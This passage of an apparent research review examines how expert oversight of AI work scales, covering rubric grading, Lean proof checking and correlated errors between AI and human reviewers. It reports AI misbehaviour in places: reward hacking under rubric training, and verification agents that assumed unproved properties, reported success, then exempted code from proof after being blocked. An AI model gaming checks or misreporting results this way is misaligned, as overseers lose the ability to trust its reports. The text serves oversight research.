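At least a quarter of the notes from the last three versions scored 100%. The clinicians' rubrics could no longer distinguish between those notes, so measuring further progress would require new criteria. A rubric can therefore stop being useful as AI improves, even if the task stays the same.

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that in finance, too, the correct figures change as companies publish new filings, and that each institution has its own rules about evidence and risk. A rubric with fixed figures is valid for one date and one institution. If it expires after three outputs, it doesn't save enough time to make up for the six hours in the earlier example.

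More general criteria last longer. At Google, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts review 4,000 real questions to a personal health assistant and draw up more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. For each new question, a model selects the criteria that apply. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the resulting scores' agreement with a separate panel of six experts was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an older method based on broad principles. However, general criteria can't include every fact that makes an answer right for one patient, so the scoring model has to work out more of those facts itself.

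### How well models grade

In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader for OpenAI's professional tasks. It compares two pieces of work, as the human experts did, rather than using a rubric. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

The grader is further from replacing experts than that five-point gap suggests, and OpenAI still recommends human graders. The average leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that require internet access, because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. The GPT-5-based grader also agreed less with experts about work from capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own output.

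Newer graders do well on individual criteria. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents write software documentation, compared a model's verdicts on 330 criteria with human ones and found 93.9% agreement. One of the researchers had settled the disputed human verdicts, so the figure doesn't show how well two independent people would agree.

A model and experts can agree on criteria and still disagree about the work as a whole. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and practicing lawyers scored the same legal documents with the same rubrics, and their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.20. The correlation was 0.375 when both compared documents in pairs instead. The rubric correlation was low partly because the lawyers' own rubric scores were a poor guide to quality.

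### Qualities that experts can't put into words

In the clinical study, the clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, for who said what, and for patients' emotions. Yang and colleagues tested the same difficulty in law. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by asking for more or less of qualities such as depth, precision and judgment. Then 51 lawyers either scored documents with rubrics that other legal experts had written or chose the better of two.

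| | Rubric scores | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Pairs in the intended order, single judgments | 54% | 67% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 min | 1.9 min |

About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the criteria mostly covered features that good and mediocre documents shared. At 1.9 minutes per direct comparison, a rubric that took an hour to write would have to replace more than 31 comparisons to save any time, even before counting time spent on audits.

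Rubrics probably miss less than the gap suggests. Better documents were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the best documents. Lawyers who chose between two documents in under two minutes may have relied on length instead of reading closely. The rubrics may also have tested different qualities from the ones the researchers varied. Unlike a preference, a rubric also shows why a document scored badly.

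### Valid answers that nobody foresaw

Fixed criteria can also reject good work, as the stricter tests of Django changes may have done in the study by Shen and colleagues. This can also happen when an expert writes a rubric from one model answer and turns that answer's choices into requirements.

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring every criterion to have evidence independent of the human-written documentation. Some criteria apply only if the AI chooses a particular approach. Lee and colleagues accept several figures when the evidence supports more than one reading of a question, provided the answer sticks to one of them. Both methods require someone to think of the alternatives in advance, and an audit has to catch any they miss.

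The opposite mistake is passing an answer that contains an error no criterion covers. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) scored AI answers to 615 business school questions with rubrics based on instructors' solutions. The best models satisfied about 88% of the criteria, but they note that the scoring generally doesn't check for false claims outside the rubric.

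### Outputs trained to satisfy the criteria

These gaps matter much more when developers train a system on rubric scores, because the system can learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on rubric scores to answer medical questions. Three leading models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. With the rubrics, these judges preferred the newer answers on 85.8% of the questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

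The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and only 8.6% was on being correct or leaving something out. Physicians' criteria in HealthBench also put most of their weight, 76.1%, on things to include. Experts can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than they can list all the ways it could mislead.

A better grader solves only part of this problem. The share of newly earned medical credits that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger grader. However, the judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the stronger grader, so most of that loss came from what the rubrics left out.

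*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar failure. Training raised a model's score on HealthBench's detailed medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria. One criterion required the model not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Because the points are added up, a model can offset missing the emergency by including easy advice such as staying hydrated.

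The researchers then grouped related criteria so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group, and added conditions that cancel a group's points. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's score. Models did all the scoring, so clinicians might find a smaller or larger loss. The loss also depends on the field, since judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in creative writing and general dialogue.

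Other researchers change the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors. But revision can create new loopholes. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), model-written rubrics for scientific papers at first scored a model's text above the experts' own. Several rounds of revision against the experts' papers reversed this, but the new rubrics also rewarded cramming a miniature paper into every section.

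Audits can catch a failure this large with fairly little expert time. If people shared the preferences of Mahmoud's judges, 30 blind comparisons between the trained and untrained models would have about a 90% chance of exposing the reversal. At 109 minutes each, the comparisons would take about 55 hours. But the auditors have to judge the whole answer without the rubric. If they only recheck whether the answer meets each criterion, they will approve the same bad answers as the grading model.

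### Who checks a model-written rubric

A model can draft a rubric for cents, but this removes only part of F. The clinicians' 17.7 minutes also covered reading the case and deciding which note was best. An expert still has to do much of that work to check a draft properly. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, models drafted the rubrics, and six experts then spent about 150 hours revising and cross-checking them.

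Rubrics written by experts still need checking. Independent experts who reviewed the rubrics in *PRBench* (2025), a test in law and finance, agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. At that rate, another expert would dispute about one criterion in a rubric of 16.

A correct answer to the task may be more useful to the grader than a list of criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), deleting the criteria made no measurable difference when the grader had the official answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that model-written rubrics fell short of experts' in earlier comparisons, where the models had no correct answer to work from. Experts would need much longer to write such an answer than to review a finished piece, 404 minutes instead of 109 on OpenAI's tasks. Even without audits, writing one would save time there only from the fourth output.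 Patel and colleagues avoided this work because their instructors had already written solutions.

Experts can save time by checking only a sample of model-written rubrics. Liu and colleagues had one model write each rubric and a model from another company challenge it. On 21 tasks, they compared the rubrics with criteria from the people who maintain the software. The rubrics covered 89% of those criteria, weighted by importance, and the other 11% would have gone unchecked without the maintainers' input.

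Lee and colleagues have experts write general guidance on evidence, calculations and scoring rather than individual rubrics. The experts also screen a bank of 200 types of task. For each new question, one model researches the correct figures and writes the rubric, and a second model reopens the sources and recalculates the figures. A person steps in only when the process fails. The cost of the guidance is spread over every output for every question, so N can be large even if each rubric is used once.

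On three finance tests, these rubrics matched 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria, including the expected figures, compared with 33% to 46% for rubrics from a single prompt. Three analysts from the company that developed the method compared rubrics without knowing which ones came from people. Each preferred the model-written rubrics overall, but they also found that some of these had missing steps or overly wide tolerances, errors that the second model had missed.

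## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

Rubrics need continuing audits because the scoring model has to interpret their wording. A formal specification is precise enough for a computer to check a proof against it. An AI system can write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small, trusted program then checks the proof. Machine checking brings the audit time v in the rubric formula F/N + v close to zero, however long the work is.

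An expert still has to confirm that the specification matches what people want. Suppose a team needs a program that sorts a mailbox by date, and specifies that no message in the output may be older than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty mailbox meets this specification, and this is easy to prove. The team also has to specify that the output contains exactly the messages that went in. A reviewer could notice the gap in a minute, however long the proof is.

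### Lean and its kernel

Most of the recent evidence comes from Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant* in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Lean reduces each proof to elementary steps, and a small component called the *kernel* checks every step against fixed rules. Authors can build on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that experts have carefully reviewed.

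A checker also filters out failed attempts without human review. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Nobody had to read its failed attempts at the other 344, because Lean had accepted none of them.

Until 2026, writing formal proofs took so much expert labor that few people did it. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September of that year to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November, they could do it in 30 hours.

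### OpenAI's 722 papers and Buzzard's four questions

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, explains how to assess such work in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. For the rest, people or AI graders have to judge the written argument. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 others that needed repairs within four days, which they call normal for research at this level.

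Buzzard asks four questions about Lean code, especially when AI wrote it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the equation holds when a, b and c are all 0. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

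The second question is whether the code compiles. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. The third and fourth questions are whether the code proves the intended statement and whether the proof is valid. Answering the last three questions mostly takes computing time, and only the first requires someone who understands the mathematics.

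Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One example is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, whose Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorems. Buzzard had no reason to think the other tests would fail, but in mid-November many of the papers had not yet gone through all of them.

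Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument to get the code to compile. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A reader can rely on a Lean proof of the right statement to know that the theorem is true, but still has to check the written argument before reusing it.

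### Checking a proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. The code was 17 million lines long. An expert who read 200 lines an hour would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 working years.

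People took about a day to establish that Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. Experts had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

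In Lean, the Riemann Hypothesis is a two-line statement that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the point 1, where mathematicians leave the function undefined but Lean assigns it a value. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, so nobody had tampered with the definitions.

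Volunteers spent some time running these checks, but a proof ten times longer would mainly have needed more computing power. This is the clearest case so far in which longer work does not take experts more time to review.

### Correct proofs of the wrong question

The website Left to Solve invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems. In late November it listed 57,410 problems, 1,939 of them with a statement in Lean, and announced that a proof checker, "not a person", decides what counts. It had so far accepted 368 proofs, mostly of known results, and had solved no open problems. By December 1, news reports credited it with 2,616 solved problems. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, reports that thousands of the accepted proofs need further review and that many answer the wrong question. DeMillo, a longtime critic of formal verification,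 gives no count.

Many such errors are likely, because agents succeed most easily where a statement is wrong. Suppose that 2% of the 1,939 statements contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove, and that agents can solve 2% of the correctly stated problems. The agents will prove about 39 misstated problems and 38 real ones, so about half of the accepted proofs will be for the wrong problem, even though 98% of the statements were right. If the site accepts disproofs, mistakes that make a statement false cause the same trouble. For example, an agent could "disprove" Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem by setting x, y and z to zero.

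In this example people would have to check 77 statements rather than 1,939, because a mistake in a statement does no harm until someone relies on a proof of it. But the site cannot call the problems solved without checking those 77.

### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026, Lean accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check part of one kind of definition. The copy of nanoda used was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a bug report.

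In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts the value of independent checkers. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs to succeed, so a second checker helps if people keep it up to date.

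Lean has since added two checkers that come with proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. A formal proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is free of contradictions. A bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still cause an error. The second checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into another programming language, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both. The Lean community used both checkers on the Riemann proof. Work on a checker takes scarce expert time, but every later proof benefits, so the expert time per judgment is tiny.

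### What AI has proved about software

Formal verification of software took even more work than formal mathematics. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. It has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof, according to Donaldson (2026). Adding one feature later took about another person-year of proof work. Donaldson, a computer scientist, worked on formal methods for 12 years and then largely switched to random testing because it could handle large programs.

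The seL4 proofs show that the code does what its specification requires. A weaker kind of proof shows only that a program is free of run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. This property takes little time to specify because it means much the same for every program. However, a program without run-time errors can still do the wrong thing.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports how much human time this work takes when AI does it. Philipp, who works at the security company secunet, supervised AI agents that wrote and verified encryption and networking software. Philipp gave general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the code or proofs. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, this took about six hours of human time, while a junior developer took about six weeks to do similar work by hand. That is a 40-fold reduction, or about 20-fold after counting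 the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions. Both figures come from one comparison, and the FrodoKEM proofs rule out only run-time errors such as overflows.

The software still had serious defects after every proof had succeeded. One FrodoKEM routine was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. In a program for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. The proofs were still valid because the specifications didn't cover these points. Standard test data exposed the first mistake, and an attempt to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, exposed the second. Neither discovery required an expert to read the specification line by line, but specialized business software rarely has published test data or an independent version to test against.

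The agents also cheated. When one could not prove some of the required properties, it used a command that told the prover to assume them, then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned the command. The agent then marked many parts of the code as exempt from proof. Some exemptions are legitimate, so a person had to review them.

### Errors that only people found

*AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written specifications are wrong. AI models wrote two versions of a specification for each of 3,037 programming exercises, one that describes the correct outputs and one that a computer can run on test cases. All the specifications passed the tests and satisfied AI judges. The researchers then tried to prove that the two versions always agreed, which exposed errors in 31 exercises, or 1%.

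Experts reviewed 300 of the exercises by hand and found errors in 21, including some in the programs. In nine cases, both versions of the specification contained the same misunderstanding of the exercise, so a proof that they agreed could not reveal it. Nine in 300 is only 3%, but these were short exercises with clear instructions. If each of 20 requirements in a larger specification independently had a 3% chance of such an error, the specification would have a 46% chance of containing at least one.

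AI-written specifications are safer to use for finding faults than for ruling them out. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built *Specula*, a system that infers what a program should do from its code, documentation and history, writes a specification, and looks for violations. It then tries to reproduce each violation in the real program, so a wrong specification rarely wastes a developer's time. Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 reported to them so far. But if it finds nothing, developers can't conclude that the program is correct unless they know that the specification left nothing out. That is hard to establish if, as Cheng, Su and colleagues believe, human review of such specifications is expensive and unreliable.

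### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

DeMillo has argued since 1979 that formal verification rests on a misunderstanding of what proofs are for. In a paper that year, he, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's papers. They write that AI has made proofs almost free to produce but human attention is still limited, so hundreds of unread papers only make it harder to find the valuable ones.

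They make three more specific objections, one of them about specifications. In 1750, Leonhard Euler stated that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. But the result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians took another century to define the solids for which the formula holds, and a proof checker could not have determined which definition they wanted.

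The second objection is that the proof checker itself needs checking, as the Collatz episode shows. DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel. De Moura's more detailed account describes two unrelated bugs instead, which makes independent checkers look more useful. DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one undetected flaw in a shared library could make any statement provable, true or false. Repeatedly checking the whole proof with several kernels reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

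Their last objection is that a proof nobody can read conveys only a single bit of information, that the theorem is true. That bit is enough for many of the judgments that developers and businesses pay for. A company running a verified program wants to know that it works, and its managers don't have to learn anything from the proof. Mathematicians usually want more. Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but considers his belief an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

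The social process also misses errors. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. AI has weakened one of the strongest arguments from 1979, that programs change constantly and each change could require as much proof work as the original. If an AI can redo the proof overnight, a change takes expert time only when it alters the specification. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) adds that programmers understand less of the code that AI writes for them, so they need another assurance that it is correct.

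DeMillo and Lipton are right that the number of results still matters. If an expert needs half an hour to compare each Lean statement with its paper, checking the 290 OpenAI theorems would take 145 hours. Longer proofs would not add to that time, but ten times as many theorems would take ten times as long.

### How the time to check a statement grows

Reading the definitions may take far longer than half an hour. DeMillo and Lipton say that mathematicians have had to spend days on the definitions in OpenAI's papers before they could assess whether the AI had understood the question. Buzzard thinks a Lean expert can usually compare the statements easily, but he describes some exceptions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain, and one of the classification of finite simple groups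 needs about 5,600. At 200 lines an hour, the first set would take more than 50 hours to read and the second about 28, compared with a few minutes for the Riemann hypothesis.

The time experts spend checking depends less on the length of the proof than on how much of the subject Mathlib already covers. Once experts have vetted a definition and added it to the library, every later theorem can use it. A new field has no such library, so its first results take the most checking.

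A proof can sometimes be evidence that its statement was written correctly. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group appears on a certain list. If one group on the list were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing, making the statement false and impossible to prove. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, and has met nobody who claims to have checked all the definitions carefully.

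Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large software projects which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of its statement. If task length grows in proportion to the proof and an expert reads only the statement, review time grows with roughly the square root of task length (b ≈ 0.5). A proof 100 times longer would then take about ten times as long to check. With task length doubling every six months, assistance would only have to halve the time a given review takes every 12 months to keep review time from rising. The study covered human-written proofs, and AI-written proofs may follow a different pattern.

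Reading formal statements takes some training, but perhaps not much. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that AI had formalized his own papers correctly. More than a dozen researchers in his field have now verified their papers. Taylor and these researchers already knew what their theorems were supposed to state, but a reviewer of someone else's work has to find this out first.

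AI can help with this comparison too. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI reviewers compared each piece of Lean code with the original paper before accepting it, and the project found several corrections to the published proof. But in the study by Wang and colleagues, AI judges had approved the nine misunderstood exercises.

### Judgments that no specification covers

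Philipp's agents also built a messaging program with windows and video. No proof could show that its interface was smooth or attractive, or that its overall design was sound. Some properties that seem hard to specify can be tested automatically. For example, encryption software can leak secrets through tiny differences in how long it takes to run, and Philipp had tools measure those differences. But nobody has a comparable test for whether a legal argument is persuasive or a financial analysis covers the right risks. Most of the professional work in OpenAI's test is of this kind.

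Other work can be partly specified. The developers of the email program could require that no change loses a message or sends it to the wrong person, while people judge whether a new layout makes mail harder to read. If checking against specifications replaced half of the review time at the same accuracy, it would offset six months of growth in task length. The remaining review time would still grow as tasks get longer.

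## Errors that the AI assistant and the reviewer share

In Wang and colleagues' study of AI-written specifications, nine errors got past every automatic check because both versions of the specification contained the same misunderstanding. A reviewer and an AI assistant can similarly share a misunderstanding. The assistant is most useful when it catches faults the reviewer would have missed. If the two tend to miss the same faults, their errors are *correlated*, and the second check adds much less than the first.

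### The chance that both miss a fault

Suppose the assistant misses a share m₁ of faults and the reviewer, working alone, misses a share m₂. The chance that both miss a given fault is

m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the AI assistant's misses and the reviewer's. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults. The ρ used in debate theory is unrelated.

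If the AI assistant and the reviewer each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, 4% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, 12% do. With a correlation of 1, the second check catches no additional faults, and 20% get through.

The same correlation increases the rate of shared misses by a larger factor when misses are rare. If each checker misses only 1% of faults and ρ is 0.1, about 0.11% of faults get past both checkers, which is about 11 times the rate for independent errors.

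### How many human checks a target needs

Suppose a team wants no more than 4% of faults to survive review. If errors are independent, the assistant and one reviewer are enough. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer misses 60% of the faults the assistant missed. If each further reviewer also misses 60% of the faults that remain, three reviewers leave 4.3% of all faults and four leave 2.6%, so the team needs four human checks instead of one. If each check takes 109 minutes, as it did for OpenAI's graders, the review takes 7.3 expert hours instead of 1.8.

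Even four may not be enough. The same 12% would result if 11% of faults were invisible to everyone and each checker missed 10% of the rest. In that case, adding similar reviewers could never reduce the share of missed faults below 11%.

A related formula gives the value of a whole panel. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

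independent judges, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges are worth less than two. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine AI judges from seven model families and got 2.2. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, all nine were wrong 51 times, where independence predicts less than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

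By the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets. But Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct. The comparison may therefore make people look more independent than they are.

### Three causes of shared errors

The AI assistant and the reviewer may miss the same faults because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all faults are easy and neither checker misses them, while each independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each then misses 20% of all faults, and both miss 8%, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent across all faults. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. It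 also cites evidence that tumors radiologists find hard to diagnose tend to be hard for AI too.

Another cause is that developers may have trained the assistant much like the system it checks. The assistant then tends to miss the errors that system is prone to, and the reviewer has to find them without help. Replacing the assistant can reduce this kind of correlation, but it doesn't make hard cases easier to judge.

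The third cause is the reviewer adopting the assistant's view, which makes their errors correlated when they weren't before. Suppose an assistant and a reviewer would each miss 20% of faults independently. The reviewer confirms every fault the assistant flags but, when the assistant finds nothing, skips the search half the time. The reviewer then misses 60% of the faults that the assistant missed, so 12% of all faults get through. That is still better than the 20% the reviewer would miss alone, and it takes less time, but it is three times the 4% a team would expect if it assumed independence.

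Reviewers may share the assistant's errors because its advice influenced them or because they would have made the same errors anyway. A team can tell these causes apart by having people judge a set of cases, first without the advice and then with it, and comparing their errors with the assistant's each time. Any extra overlap once they see the advice comes from its influence.

### Models that make the same mistakes

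The best-known evidence on similar training comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, who compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers built a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

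Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, using the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42.

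Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. AI judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

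*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

Newer models show the pattern too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers.

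| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors in the answer key may account for part of this, because accurate judges are all marked wrong when they reject a mistaken answer. Random errors in the key barely changed the correlation among weaker judges, but they would matter more for judges that are seldom wrong.

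Difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the overlap between models. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each pair, the correlation among the strong models barely changed. But a question can be hard for strong models in ways that neither small models nor human disagreement would reveal, so these measures of difficulty may miss some of its effect.

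Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that the measure used by Goel and colleagues also counts agreement on right answers. They looked only at cases where at least one model was wrong. Across 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and ten sets of questions, pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than chance. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by how much better their texts compress together than apart. The excess was about half as large for the least similar pairs. A developer could use that comparison to choose an assistant without any expert time, though nobody has tested whether a panel chosen this way catches more faults.

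All of these studies use questions with fixed answers. In open-ended review, a checker can look up sources and run code, which may make its errors less like the author's. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that even a model checking its own work can catch mistakes if it focuses on one claim, sees where several attempts disagree, and gathers new evidence.

### What 45 scientists found in AI and human reviews

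Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended expert review in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists judged 2,960 separate criticisms. A model was then used to compare pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and to classify whether they made the same point about the same part of the paper.

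| Who wrote the two criticisms | Pairs that made the same point |
|---|---|
| Two AI reviewers | 20.9% |
| Two people | 3.4% |
| One AI reviewer and one person | 5.1% (interval 0.3% to 9.0%) |

The contrast is smaller than it looks because the AI reviewers wrote about four criticisms each and people wrote about nine, and the share of matching pairs of criticisms falls as lists get longer. If two reviewers have half their points in common, 12.5% of pairs match when each makes four points and 5.6% when each makes nine. Length could therefore account for a factor of about two, but the gap between AI reviewers and human reviewers is a factor of six.

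A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points in a person's review, roughly as many as another person did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, compared with the roughly 61% expected if they had missed points independently. An author who replaced three human reviewers with three AI reviewers would therefore lose more than half of the specific criticisms.

Using one AI reviewer alongside people looks much more useful. Among the AI criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. The AI reviewers also read the authors' code more readily. One scientist admitted rarely doing this because it takes so long. The AI reviewers' most common weakness was not knowing a field's norms. For example, one asked particle physicists to publish material that their laboratory keeps internal, which a specialist would have known not to expect.

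The study measures which points reviewers raised, not which real faults they missed, so it can't be used to estimate ρ. Litvak (2026) could count the misses in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the time a person would need to test the pooled criticisms is unknown.

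### Measuring the overlap before using an assistant

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure shared errors before they adopt an AI system. Clinicians first record their own diagnosis, the AI judges the same cases separately, and evaluators count how often only one was wrong and how often both were. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err on 9.5%, the AI on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would err on 0.71%. A correlation of only about 0.1 therefore roughly doubles the number of cases on which both fail.

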